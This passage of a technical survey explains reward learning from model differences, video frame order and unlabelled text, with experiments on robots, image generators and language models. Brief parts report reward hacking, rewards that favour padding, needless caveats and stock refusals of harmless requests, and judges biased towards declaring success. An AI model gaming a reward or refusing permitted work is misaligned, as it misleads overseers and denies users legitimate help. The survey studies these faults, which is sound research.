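### The reward as the missing steering term

Nuti and colleagues reversed the problem. They started with a base model with score $s^{(1)}$ and an expert model with score $s^{(2)}$, and looked for the function $\rho$ that steers the base model into the expert model. Steering adds $\nabla_x\rho$ to the base model's score, so the two models match if

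$$\nabla_x \rho(x,t) = s^{(2)}(x,t) - s^{(1)}(x,t).$$

They proved that the difference between the two models is the only steering term that makes the base model reproduce the expert model's whole denoising process. The proof assumes that both models start from the same noise, receive the same random disturbances along the way, and have outputs that vary smoothly. Adding the difference gives the base model the same equation as the expert model, so it follows the same path. Any term that always produced this path would have to equal the difference at every point on it. Since the random disturbances can take the path near any point, that term must equal the difference everywhere.

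If both scores are exact, their difference is the gradient of $\log p^{(2)}_t - \log p^{(1)}_t$. The reward is therefore the log density ratio plus a constant, and integrating the score difference along any path from a reference point recovers it. In GAIL, the corresponding log ratio approaches zero as the learner improves, but here the base model stays fixed, so the reward remains informative.

Suppose ordinary behaviour is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and expert behaviour is drawn from one with mean 2 and the same variance.

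- The scores are $-x$ and $-(x-2)$, which differ by 2 everywhere. A function with a slope of 2 is $\rho(x) = 2x$ plus a constant.
- The log density ratio is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 = 2x - 2$, which agrees.
- Multiplying the ordinary density by $e^{2x}$ gives $e^{-x^2/2+2x}$, which is proportional to $e^{-(x-2)^2/2}$, the expert density.

Noise shrinks the difference to $2/(1+\sigma_t^2)$. At $\sigma_t = 3$ it is 0.2, because heavy noise makes the two kinds of behaviour look alike. The reward network therefore takes the noise level as an input, and its output at zero noise is the reward for real behaviour.

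In this example, the reward is 4 for the expert's typical value of 2 and 20 for a value of 10, which the expert almost never produces. If $x$ were a driving speed, an agent trained on this reward alone would drive as fast as it could. The reward describes the expert correctly only in combination with the base model, which makes extreme values improbable.

### When learned scores are not gradients

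A neural network outputs a list of numbers, and ordinary diffusion training does not force that list to be the gradient of any function. In two dimensions, for instance, the arrows $(-y, x)$ point anticlockwise around the origin. No reward can have these arrows as its gradient, because it would have to increase all the way round a circle and still return to its starting value. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as cyclic preferences, in which one action beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

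Real networks have this problem to some degree. *Are We Really Learning the Score Function?* (2025) reports numerical tests in which trained diffusion networks were not exact gradients. *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) measured the non-gradient part of networks trained on physics simulations and found it small but not zero.

Nuti and colleagues therefore take the gradient field closest to the difference in scores:

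$$h_t = \arg\min_{f}\int \big\| f(x) - \big(s^{(2)}(x,t) - s^{(1)}(x,t)\big)\big\|^2\,dx,$$

where $f$ ranges over gradients and limits of gradients. This is a projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane, and it has exactly one answer if the difference is square-integrable. If the difference is $(1 - 0.1y,\; 0.1x)$ and the data lie evenly in all directions around the origin, the best fit to those data keeps $(1,0)$, discards the rotation and gives the reward $x$.

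The part that the projection discards may not matter much. *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models* (Horvat and Pfister, 2024) showed that a model can generate exactly the right distribution even if its output isn't a gradient. It also showed that an output can be exactly a gradient and still be wrong, so the projection removes contradictions from the reward but not errors.

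### Training the reward network

The projection leads directly to a training loss for a reward network $\rho_\theta$:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t}\Big[\big\|\nabla_x\rho_\theta(x_t,t) - \big(s^{(2)}(x_t,t) - s^{(1)}(x_t,t)\big)\big\|^2\Big].$$

1. Take a trajectory from the data and add noise at a random level.
2. Run both diffusion models on the noisy trajectory and subtract their outputs.
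3. Compute the gradient of the reward network's output with respect to the trajectory.
4. Adjust the network to bring this gradient closer to the difference, and repeat.

To get rewards for single steps, Nuti and colleagues can define $\rho_\theta$ as the average of a smaller network's outputs for each state and action. If the original data are unavailable, they can use samples from the two models instead.

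The projection weights all points equally, but the loss weights them by how often noisy data land there. The loss therefore works in the example with two normal distributions, even though the difference is 2 along the whole line and the integral of its square is infinite. As with GAIL, though, the loss doesn't constrain the reward for behaviour far from all the data.

### Mazes, walking robots and images

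The first experiments used four simulated mazes in which a ball had to reach a goal. For each maze, Nuti and colleagues trained a base model on runs between random points and eight expert models on runs to eight fixed goals, which gave 32 experts. They then learned a reward five times for each expert.

To test the rewards, they used a simple classifier to tell expert runs from ordinary ones by predicted reward alone. Its accuracy averaged 83.8%, compared with 50% for guessing, but ranged from 65% to 97% across experts. The highest reward was within one grid cell of the true goal in 78% of cases. In a smaller test of 24 cases, using 10,000 recorded steps instead of 10 million, this fell only to 75%.

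New agents trained on the learned rewards earned on average 74% as much as agents trained on the true reward. The average was about 80% in the two simple mazes and 67% in the two complicated ones, although the learned rewards' peaks were equally accurate in both. Finding the goal is therefore only part of learning a useful reward. The test favoured the method, because the ordinary runs covered the whole maze and the two datasets differed mainly in the goal.

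The next experiments used three simulated robots that had to run forwards. Nuti and colleagues learned a reward by comparing a model trained on poor runs with one trained on expert runs, then used that reward to steer the poor model. They also steered a better, medium-level model that they had not used to learn the reward. For comparison, they steered both models with a discriminator trained to tell poor runs from expert ones.

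| Model and task | Unsteered | Discriminator | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, HalfCheetah | 30.4 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| Poor, Hopper | 24.7 | 25.1 | 27.0 |
| Poor, Walker2d | 28.2 | 28.0 | 38.4 |
| Medium, HalfCheetah | 59.4 | 70.8 | 69.3 |
| Medium, Hopper | 58.8 | 59.4 | 65.0 |
| Medium, Walker2d | 96.1 | 96.8 | 102.1 |

The poor model averaged 27.8 unsteered, 27.8 with the discriminator and 32.4 with the learned reward. About three quarters of the gain came from Walker2d, and the steered model still scored far below the unsteered medium model, which scored 71.4. The learned reward probably did better because steering depends on the slope being right, and a discriminator can separate two very different datasets with almost any slope, even though in theory it contains the same log density ratio.

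Steering was also sensitive to its settings. On Hopper, scores ranged from 19.7 to 25.0 depending on the guidance scale and when steering stopped, and the lowest score was worse than with no steering. Choosing the settings well requires some way to measure performance.

Finally, Nuti and colleagues compared the image generator Stable Diffusion with Safe Stable Diffusion, a version that produces less violent and hateful imagery, on 4,703 prompts designed to provoke unsafe images. The learned reward separated the two models' outputs with over 90% accuracy. The images with the highest rewards were harmless, and those with the lowest were typically disturbing. The two generators have the same weights and differ only in sampling, which the safe one steers away from undesirable prompts, so people had already specified most of what the reward captured.

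### What the method needs

Unlike classical IRL, relative reward learning needs no simulator and no practice in the environment. Learning the reward took a few hours on one graphics processor, though training each of the planning models took about a day.

However, someone has to supply two models and know which is better. Swapping them changes the reward in the normal example from $2x$ to $-2x$, and the training loss is just as low. In the robot experiments, the datasets were already sorted by true reward. Without that sorting, people would have to judge which data is better, though they would make only one judgement per dataset rather than one per trajectory.

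### Better behaviour or just different behaviour?

Even when one model is better than another overall, some of the differences between them may not be improvements. In the delivery robot example, suppose the expert is the earlier demonstrator, who crashes on 5% of trips and has an average true return of 8. We can compare this expert with a reckless base model, which averages 4, or a cautious one, which averages 6.6.

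| Route | Expert | Reckless base | Log ratio | Cautious base | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 50% | 0.34 | 35% | 0.69 |
| Long | 25% | 25% | 0 | 60% | −0.88 |
| Crash | 5% | 25% | −1.61 | 5% | 0 |

The reward ranks the routes correctly with the reckless base, but with the cautious base it ranks a crash above the long route. The expert crashes as often as the cautious base, so crashing gets a neutral score, while the long route gets a penalty because the cautious base takes it more often than the expert does. Steering the cautious base with this reward would still reproduce the expert perfectly, so a steering test would not reveal the error.

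Two models can also differ in their values without the difference being evidence that either gives better answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) computed the log ratio between pairs of language models and treated it as a reward. They asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word. In the reward that would turn Google's Gemma 2 2B into Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 tokens (words or parts of words) and "Love" ranked second to last. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families.

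Christian and colleagues also had to correct the log ratio for rare words. If one model gives a nonsense token a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9. A sensible word whose probability rises from 10% to 50% has a log ratio of only 1.6. They therefore multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which reduces the nonsense token's score to almost nothing and gives the sensible word 0.48.

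The difference between two models is more informative when one was made by tuning the other on a reward. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many methods for tuning a diffusion model this way amount to matching the original model's score plus a term derived from the reward. Subtracting the original score from the tuned model's score should then recover that term. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the implied reward includes an unknown constant for each prompt, so it can be used to compare images made from the same prompt but not images made from different prompts.

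Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, give evidence that the difference between an original model and its tuned version contains most of what reinforcement learning achieves. They took six image models tuned this way and fitted a small set of constant vectors that, when added inside the original model, made its output match the tuned model's. The fitting used no reward, but it recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in reward. However, only two of six tuned video models scored reliably higher than their originals on the reward tested, so in the other four cases there was little support for assuming that the tuned model was better.

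### Rewards from a single model

Some later work removes the need for a separate base model. Ji and colleagues train one diffusion policy on expert actions, and design its network so that its output is always the gradient of a single function. If the expert is Boltzmann-rational, the score with respect to the action is proportional to the gradient of the action's long-term value, so this function ranks the actions available in each state. Because the function contains an unknown constant for each state, it can't show whether one junction is better than another, even though it can rank the turns at each.

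When Ji and colleagues used the function directly as a reward, it tended to keep simulated robots in familiar states instead of moving them towards the goal. They fixed this by subtracting the average score of 16 random actions in the same state, which restores the comparison between expert and non-expert behaviour. In two manipulation tasks, agents trained on the corrected reward did almost as well as agents trained on a detailed true reward. Adding a reward for success, which people have to define, gave the best results. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) uses the same relation between scores and values to train each part of an IRL system only once.

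*CANDOR* (2026) extracts a reward from a difference within one image generator. The model removes noise from an image twice, once with the text prompt and once without it. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the error without the prompt to the error with it, so it is higher when the prompt makes the image easier to reconstruct. This requires no labels, but it measures how well an image fits its prompt, which is only one part of quality.

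### Auditing language models

Nuti and colleagues suggested that relative rewards could help people find hidden biases in models. The method is useful for this because it captures every difference, good or bad. A follow-up on language models, *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025), separated the output of each layer of a fine-tuned model into what the original layer would have produced and the difference due to fine-tuning. Increasing this difference by 25% in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%, a side effect that a test of helpfulness would probably miss.

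*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a full reward function. It studies models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learned from people's preferences scores the answers. The method trains a new network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains four answers from the original model. The ideal score for this task is again the log density ratio, plus a constant that depends on the prompt.

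Beigi and colleagues knew which reward models had been used in training, so they could compare the reconstructed rewards with the actual ones. For five reward models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.81 to 0.89, and they ordered 84% to 88% of answer pairs the same way. New models trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons against the original models.

An accurate reconstruction of a reward also reproduces its faults. Beigi and colleagues split the reconstructed reward into features and found that some rewarded padding, repetition and needless caveats, and others rewarded stock refusals. Retraining with a penalty on the faulty features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. To identify these features, they needed 100 to 500 examples that people had already labelled as reward hacking, because the log ratio showed what training had changed but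 not which changes were bad.

Even when the comparison is accurate, some ambiguity about the reward remains. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) addresses this by applying Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models. It narrows the distribution over rewards with successive rounds of evidence and flags prompts for which the inferred reward is too uncertain to trust.

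## From 2024 to 2026, rewards from the order of events in video

The difference between two models is useful as a reward only if someone knows which model is better. In a video of a successful attempt, the order of the frames provides a ranking, because later frames are usually nearer the goal than earlier ones. If a video shows the delivery robot at the depot, then halfway along the short route, then at the customer's door, the order ranks those three positions without human labels. This method doesn't need a record of the robot's actions, so researchers can also use videos of people doing chores.

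Roboticists call the resulting networks progress reward models. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) uses the term broadly, for models that output a chance of success, a percentage of progress, a comparison of two trajectories, or a reward program.

### Ranking frames

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, assumed that demonstrators act optimally and that optimal behaviour moves steadily towards the goal. Their method takes two frames from the same video and trains a network $u(s)$ to score the later one higher, using the same pairwise loss as T-REX. If the starting frame has a score of zero, the modelled probability that state $s$ is further along than the start is

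$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u(s)}}.$$

The logarithm of this probability can serve as a reward. It is −0.69 for the starting frame, −0.13 for a frame with a score of 2, and close to zero for much higher scores.

However, the videos don't constrain the network's scores for states they never show. Yang and colleagues illustrated this with 20 demonstrations in a simulated maze with two walls. The network gave high scores to areas that no demonstrator had entered, and an agent that always moved towards higher scores would not necessarily have reached the goal. They therefore added a classifier $D$, like GAIL's discriminator, that learns to tell video frames from the learner's own:

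$$r(s) = \log p(s) + \alpha\big[\log D(s) - \log(1-D(s))\big].$$

The second term estimates the log density ratio, so it penalises states that the learner visits more often than the demonstrators do. It can easily outweigh the first term. With $\alpha = 1$, a classifier output of one third lowers the reward by 0.69, which equals the full difference in $\log p$ between the starting frame and a perfect score. In states unlike those in the videos, the reward therefore mostly measures resemblance to the videos. If the videos show only the short route, the second term penalises the long route for looking unfamiliar, just as it penalises a crash.

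In eight simulated robot-arm tasks, Rank2Reward clearly outperformed the alternatives at hammering, opening a drawer, pressing a button and assembling parts. A method based on optimal transport did better at opening a door and pushing. On a real arm, Rank2Reward learned even the harder tasks in under two hours of practice. GAIL could reach and push but failed at the rest. In a sweeping task, it left 60% of the objects on the table, while Rank2Reward left none.

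### Predicting progress

Rank2Reward needs a new network for every task. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PROGRESSOR*, train one network for many tasks by also showing it where the task starts and ends. The network receives a starting frame $i$, a current frame $j$ and a goal frame $g$, and learns to predict

$$\frac{j-i}{g-i}.$$

The target is 0.25 for frame 50 of a stretch from frame 0 to frame 200. The network predicts a normal distribution instead of a single number. The reward is the mean of this distribution minus 0.4 times its entropy, so greater uncertainty lowers the reward.

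While the learner practises, the network also trains on the learner's frames, with a target of 0.9 times its current prediction. Ayalew and colleagues call this push-back. If each update reached its target, ten updates would lower a prediction of 0.8 to 0.28. The network also continues to train on the expert videos, which should keep its predictions high for similar frames.

Ayalew and colleagues tested PROGRESSOR on six simulated tasks against five other methods, including Rank2Reward. On drawer opening and hammering, it earned higher returns than the others with only 10% of the training budget. Push-back helped most on difficult tasks. But on a simple reaching task, the agent succeeded early and then got worse. The team suspects push-back had begun to penalise behaviour that already looked like the expert's. Xu and Denil had raised the same objection to GAIL.

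For the real-robot tests, the network trained on about 1.3 million frames of first-person video of people working in kitchens, and on no robot footage. The team then recorded 20 successful and 20 failed demonstrations of each of four tasks. For each task, a policy learned to copy all 40 demonstrations, with more weight on steps with higher predicted reward. On average, these policies succeeded more often than policies trained with equal weights or with any of three other reward models. The advantage was largest for pushing a block and opening a drawer.

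The failures in this test were mild. The gripper missed a handle by a few centimetres, or the block stopped halfway. A reward can detect such failures by their lack of progress, and the test doesn't show whether it would score missing a cup higher than smashing one.

### Vision-language models that estimate progress

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, started from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, meaning one that takes both images and text as input. They collected videos from 24 sources, comprising 20 sets of robot recordings, two of people handling objects and two from simulators. From each episode they took eleven frames, at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of its length, and labelled each frame with its position. They then trained three separate models:

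- The comparison model decides which of two frames is closer to the goal, and gives a reward of 1 or −1.
- The progress model rates a frame from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
- The completion model decides whether the task is finished.

Training reduced the progress model's average error from 0.38 to 0.30, which is still large. If the test frames are spread evenly over the eleven positions, as the training frames are, a model that always output 0.5 would have an average error of 0.27. Such a model would be useless as a reward, however, because it would give every state the same score. The trained model ordered 80% of pairs of states correctly, judged by the simulator's measurements, on runs by the robot policy that Wu and colleagues wanted to improve.

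That policy succeeded in 55.6% of attempts at a set of simulated tasks. Further training on the progress reward raised this to 58.9%, compared with 60.7% for training on the simulator's true reward. Training on the original Qwen3-VL's progress ratings instead lowered it to 54.4%, and training on the sum of all three learned rewards gave 55.3%. The progress reward's gain of 3.3 points is only slightly larger than the variation between repeated evaluations of the same trained policy, which was about two to three points.

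The results on real robots were clearer. Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks and scored them with the progress model. They repeated the best recordings in the training data, cut others off shortly after their peak score and discarded the worst. They then retrained the policy by imitation. The table shows success rates over 60 trials.

| Task | Before | Recordings scored by original Qwen3-VL | Recordings scored by trained model |
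|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Can onto cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Opening a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Tissue out of box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The trained model helped on every task. The original model's scores more than halved the success rate on the drawer task, so using a poor progress estimate can be worse than using none.

### Preferences as a shaping potential

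One way to limit the damage from such errors is to use the model's judgement only for potential-based shaping. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) show a small vision-language model two images of the agent's surroundings and a short description of the goal, and ask which image is closer to it. A network learns scores from these answers with the pairwise loss. They squeeze the scores into the range from 0 to 0.9 and use them as the potential. The agent still receives the true reward of 1 for being in a goal state, plus the shaping reward.

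Suppose the model mistakes a crashed robot for one that has delivered its parcel, and scores the crash 0.9. If the score were the reward, the agent would receive 0.9 at every step it stayed crashed. If the score is used as a potential instead, then ignoring discounting, the agent receives 0.9 once and loses it when the run ends, because final states have a potential of zero. The mistake may still lead the agent to explore in the wrong direction, but it can't make crashing the best policy.

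The models' accuracy ranged from 48% to 75% over seven tasks, where always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. One of the two models chose the second image at least 80% of the time. The agent still learned faster with the shaped reward than with the true reward alone on all seven tasks, though only slightly faster on the two where accuracy was at chance. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, uses such learned scores directly as the reward. For a fair comparison, Müller and Kudenko added the true reward to its scores, but the scores still interfered with learning on three tasks. They also replaced the model with a program that gave the wrong answer every time. The agent learned slowly at first but still learned to open the door.

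This protection depends on having a true reward. Without one, shaping gives every policy the same total reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from. The simulator detected success in these experiments, but someone would have to build a detector for a real kitchen.

### When later frames are not closer to the goal

Real recordings don't always move steadily towards the goal. Consider a ten-minute video in which the delivery robot eventually succeeds:

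- If it waits at a gate from minute 4 to minute 7, nearly identical frames get labels from 0.4 to 0.7. This does little harm, because the network can only learn an average for them.
- If it spends the first four minutes driving up a closed road, the frame at the dead end gets 0.4. This is more than the depot gets, although the robot is now further from the customer.
- If it must unload three parcels to reach the right one and then put them back, a model that has learned from videos of people loading vans may treat the unloading as lost progress.
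- If it crashes and the video stays in the collection anyway, the wreck gets a label of 1.

*Grana* (2026) gives a real example of a 19-second detour. A robot loses a screw, picks up a drill, brings it to the empty hole, puts the drill back and then returns for the screw. Labels based on time would rise throughout, but *Grana* holds progress at six of nine subtasks during the detour. Progress then rises as the robot recovers the screw, and reaches seven of nine when the screw is in.

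Even good demonstrations contain slips and second attempts. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, tested three existing reward models on recordings of four real-robot tasks. One was *Robometer* (2026), which detects failures by looking for drops or stalls in predicted progress. In clean successes, its scores correlated with the order of frames at 0.994. But it rarely (9% of the time) scored the moments before a mistake above the moment when the robot had to start correcting it. The other two models did so 30% and 33% of the time.

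Qin and colleagues' own method reached 74%. It requires a person to mark when each correction begins, and trains the model to score that moment lower than the moments before and after. Policies trained with its scores succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 63% for the best progress-based alternative tested.

*ProgressFlip* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gets similar information from human operators who take control when a robot is about to fail. On its tasks, four models trained by other methods ordered the frames of successful runs almost perfectly, but scored 46 to 56, where 50 is chance, at detecting failures around these takeovers. ProgressFlip scored 65 in simulation and 70 on real robots. Its training treats progress before a takeover as negative but doesn't specify how negative, because a stalled robot loses progress at a different rate from one that knocks things over.

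Policies trained with ProgressFlip's scores succeeded in 70.8% of trials on average, against 59.2% for the next-best model. ProgressFlip had no advantage on a pouring task. Operators had to step in before any liquid spilled, so the recordings contained little of the behaviour that leads to a spill.

### Telling failure from success

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) contains tests that a model can't pass just by raising its score over time. In one, a successful recording plays forwards and then backwards, so the score should rise and then fall. In another, the robot returns to states that look the same but represent different amounts of progress. The recovery test checks whether scores fall after an error, rise during an attempt to fix it, and then move in the right direction depending on whether the fix worked. The last column shows how often a successful attempt ended with a higher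 score than a failed one. In every column, 100 is perfect.

| Model | Order of frames | Forwards, then backwards | Similar-looking states | Error and recovery | Success above failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward-32B | 93.6 | 25.3 | 90.7 | 16.0 | 59.8 |
| Robometer-4B | 86.1 | 89.4 | 2.4 | 24.8 | 81.3 |
| Flora | 94.2 | 83.4 | 90.5 | 26.5 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.3 | 88.5 | 52.2 | 28.2 | 88.6 |
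| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.4 | 81.4 | 55.6 | 23.3 | 88.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5 | 96.2 | 89.8 | 32.5 | 90.4 |

TOPReward, which uses a vision-language model's probability that the task is complete, orders frames well but tends to keep raising its score when a recording is played backwards. The best recent models have largely overcome this problem and usually score successes above failures. Scoring recovery from a mistake is much harder. The recovery test is strict because the score must move in the right direction at every stage, but a model whose scores rose or fell at random would still pass about 17% of the time. Several models raised their scores during an attempted fix and then failed to lower them when the fix didn't work.

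Deciding whether a single attempt succeeded is harder than ranking a success above a failure. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, and three quarters of the failures arose naturally. The best of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. The test did not include the newest models in the table above. No model exceeded 60% when the outcome depended on whether parts had made contact, as in assembly. The team examined one model's reasoning in detail and found a bias towards declaring success when the evidence was unclear, which is more dangerous in a reward than a bias towards declaring failure.

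All five models trained specifically to detect failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, answered "failure" almost regardless of what the recording showed, although it had the highest recovery score in *RoboValue* among models that saw no demonstration of the task. Cropping the image to the part that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by about two points.

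Individual errors can be severe. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it, so an agent trained on those scores would learn to leave the drawer closed.

### Who chose the videos

The videos that Wu and colleagues call unlabelled came from collections of successful or demonstrative episodes, each with a written description of its task. Someone had chosen the task, recorded people or robots doing it and kept the recordings that went well. That amounts to one label per video, which the method then spreads over thousands of images using the order of the frames. These labels contain no information about which failures are worst. A robot that crashes outside the customer's door may look 90% finished, so the reward could score the crash just below a delivery,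 although their true returns are −10 and 10.

A vision-language model may have more information to use, because its training text includes a lot of human writing about why crashes are bad. Prompts add more human input. Liu and colleagues instructed GPT-6.1 Sol to remember completed work and to lower its estimate when the robot undid some of it, and these instructions may partly explain its high scores on both tests.

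## From 2024 to 2026, rewards for language models from unlabelled text and the model's own answers

Since 2024, researchers have trained rewards for language models on example answers and ordinary web pages, without asking anyone to compare two answers. They have also computed rewards from a model's own answers, using only how often the answers agree or how confident the model is in them.

### Demonstrations written as text

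A language model writes one token at a time. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) treats this as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. The reward comes when the answer is complete.

For a language model, a demonstration is a good answer to a question. Developers usually use such answers for supervised fine-tuning, or behavioural cloning, which trains the model to predict each token of the answer. To get a reward instead, Sun and van der Schaar train a discriminator $D$ to tell good answers from ordinary ones, as in GAIL, and use $\log D - \log(1-D)$ as the reward.

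The obvious training data would be the demonstrations as good examples and the untrained model's answers as bad ones. But the demonstrations usually come from a person or a stronger model, with different habits of wording and formatting. A discriminator can separate the two sources by these habits alone, which invites reward hacking. Sun and van der Schaar therefore use a different pair:

1. Fine-tune the model on the demonstrations.
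2. Take answers from the fine-tuned model as good examples and answers from the original model as bad ones.
3. Train the discriminator on these examples.
4. Sample several answers from the fine-tuned model and keep the one with the highest reward.

Both sets of answers now come from versions of the same model, so they differ in fewer irrelevant ways. The ideal reward is again the log density ratio between two models, as in Nuti and colleagues' work on diffusion. Suppose fine-tuning raises the share of refusals to a question from 20% to 60%. The reward is then $\log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10$ for a refusal and $\log(0.4/0.8) = -0.69$ for all other answers taken together. These rewards are the same whether the question was dangerous or the demonstrator was overcautious.

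In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote about 25,600 demonstrations of harmless answers and 42,700 of helpful ones. Two small models learned from these demonstrations, GPT-2 for harmlessness and Gemma 2B for helpfulness. GPT-4 then compared the answers selected by the new reward with two alternatives.

| Task | Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Answers selected by a reward trained on human preferences | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
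| Harmless | Fine-tuned model without selection | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Helpful | Answers selected by a reward trained on human preferences | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |
| Helpful | Fine-tuned model without selection | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |

The reward learned from demonstrations did better on harmlessness than the one trained on preferences, and slightly worse on helpfulness. It needed no preference labels of its own, but OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on human feedback, so human preferences probably shaped the demonstrations. GPT-4 may also favour answers that resemble its own.

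### True continuations against mismatched ones

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, did without demonstrations. They cut passages of web text in two and trained a network to score the true continuation of each beginning above continuations from other passages. For a batch of $B$ passages with beginnings $p_i$ and continuations $r_i$, the loss is

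$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i} -\log\sigma\big(s(p_i,r_i)-s(p_i,r_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $s$ is the network's score. This is the pairwise loss from T-REX, and a batch of 32 passages provides 992 comparisons. Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, the scores themselves can drift or become very large. Fan and colleagues therefore add a penalty on squared scores. When they used the reward to pick the best of several answers to maths problems, the penalty raised the gain in accuracy from 2.8 to 5.4 points.

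The training text was 11 million tokens from web pages about mathematics. Fan and colleagues tested the rewards on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores better answers above worse ones. A reward network based on Llama-3.2-3B scored up to 7.7 points higher than before training, with gains of up to 16.1 points on maths and up to 5.4 on safety questions, which have little in common with the training text. These are the highest gains at any point during training, so they somewhat overstate the improvement.

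The gain depended heavily on the choice of wrong continuations. When Fan and colleagues cut passages only at the ends of sentences, the average gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. Their procedure discarded many passages, and those left in a batch tended to come from unrelated pages, which are easy to tell apart. When they allowed cuts anywhere, a batch often contained neighbouring passages from the same page, so the network had to use finer details of the content.

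Fan and colleagues also used a larger reward network, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to train language models on two sets of maths problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model then solved. The Skywork rewards came from 26 million curated preference pairs.

| Reward used in training | MATH, 3B model | GSM8K, 3B model | MATH, 8B model | GSM8K, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
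| No further training | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Reward network before it saw web text | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Reward network trained on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork, 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The web-text reward did about as well as the Skywork rewards on GSM8K, and beat one of them on MATH with the smaller model. However, 13.1 of the smaller model's 15.2-point gain on MATH could be had from a reward network with no reward training (second row). Training on web text improved the results in all four columns, but by only 0.7 to 2.1 points.

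### Changing one fact

If the wrong continuations are random, the ideal score is the logarithm of how many times more likely a continuation is after the given beginning than in general. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, point out that such a score measures whether two things share a topic, and can rank an accurate answer and an inaccurate one equally. For instance, after "The short route was closed, so the robot", the continuations "took the long route" and "drove into the barrier" get the same score if each is 50 times as likely there as in general.

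Li and colleagues extended the method to images and made the wrong examples more informative. They started with 70,000 captions from the web and changed a detail in most of them. In a caption about two brown horses beside a red fence, the fence might become blue. The author and style stay the same and the length barely changes, so the reward has fewer irrelevant differences to learn. As in D-REX, the ranking relies on the fact that an example is easier to make worse than better.

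The reward itself is very small. Li and colleagues run the image and caption through Qwen3-VL, whose weights they leave unchanged. They average its internal state at one layer over the caption's tokens to get a vector $h$, and learn only a list of weights $w$, so that the score is $s = w \cdot h$. The smallest version has 2,048 weights. The loss compares each true caption in a batch of eight with every altered one:

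$$L = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_i^+ - s_j^-)\big), \qquad \beta = 0.1.$$

If we ignore the comparisons between a caption and its own altered version, the ideal score is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{q}$ plus a constant, where $p$ is the probability of a caption among the true ones and $q$ its probability among the altered ones. The reward therefore measures how different an answer looks from the altered captions, and Li and colleagues note that it has no term for how wrong the answer is. If the alterations often change colours but never add a fire, a caption with the wrong fence colour could score below one that mentions a fire that isn't there.

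With the largest Qwen3-VL model tested, the reward scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, against 65.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and matched GPT-4o on two other benchmarks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so it is a weak baseline for late 2026. On one of those two benchmarks, MMRB2, the same Qwen model scored higher when asked to judge the answers directly (64.6%) than the reward did (59.9%). The method used human labels only to choose which layer to read, but in one test the chosen layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer.

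Other ways of choosing the wrong examples worked badly:

- With captions from other images, the reward ordered 99% of its training pairs correctly but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model.
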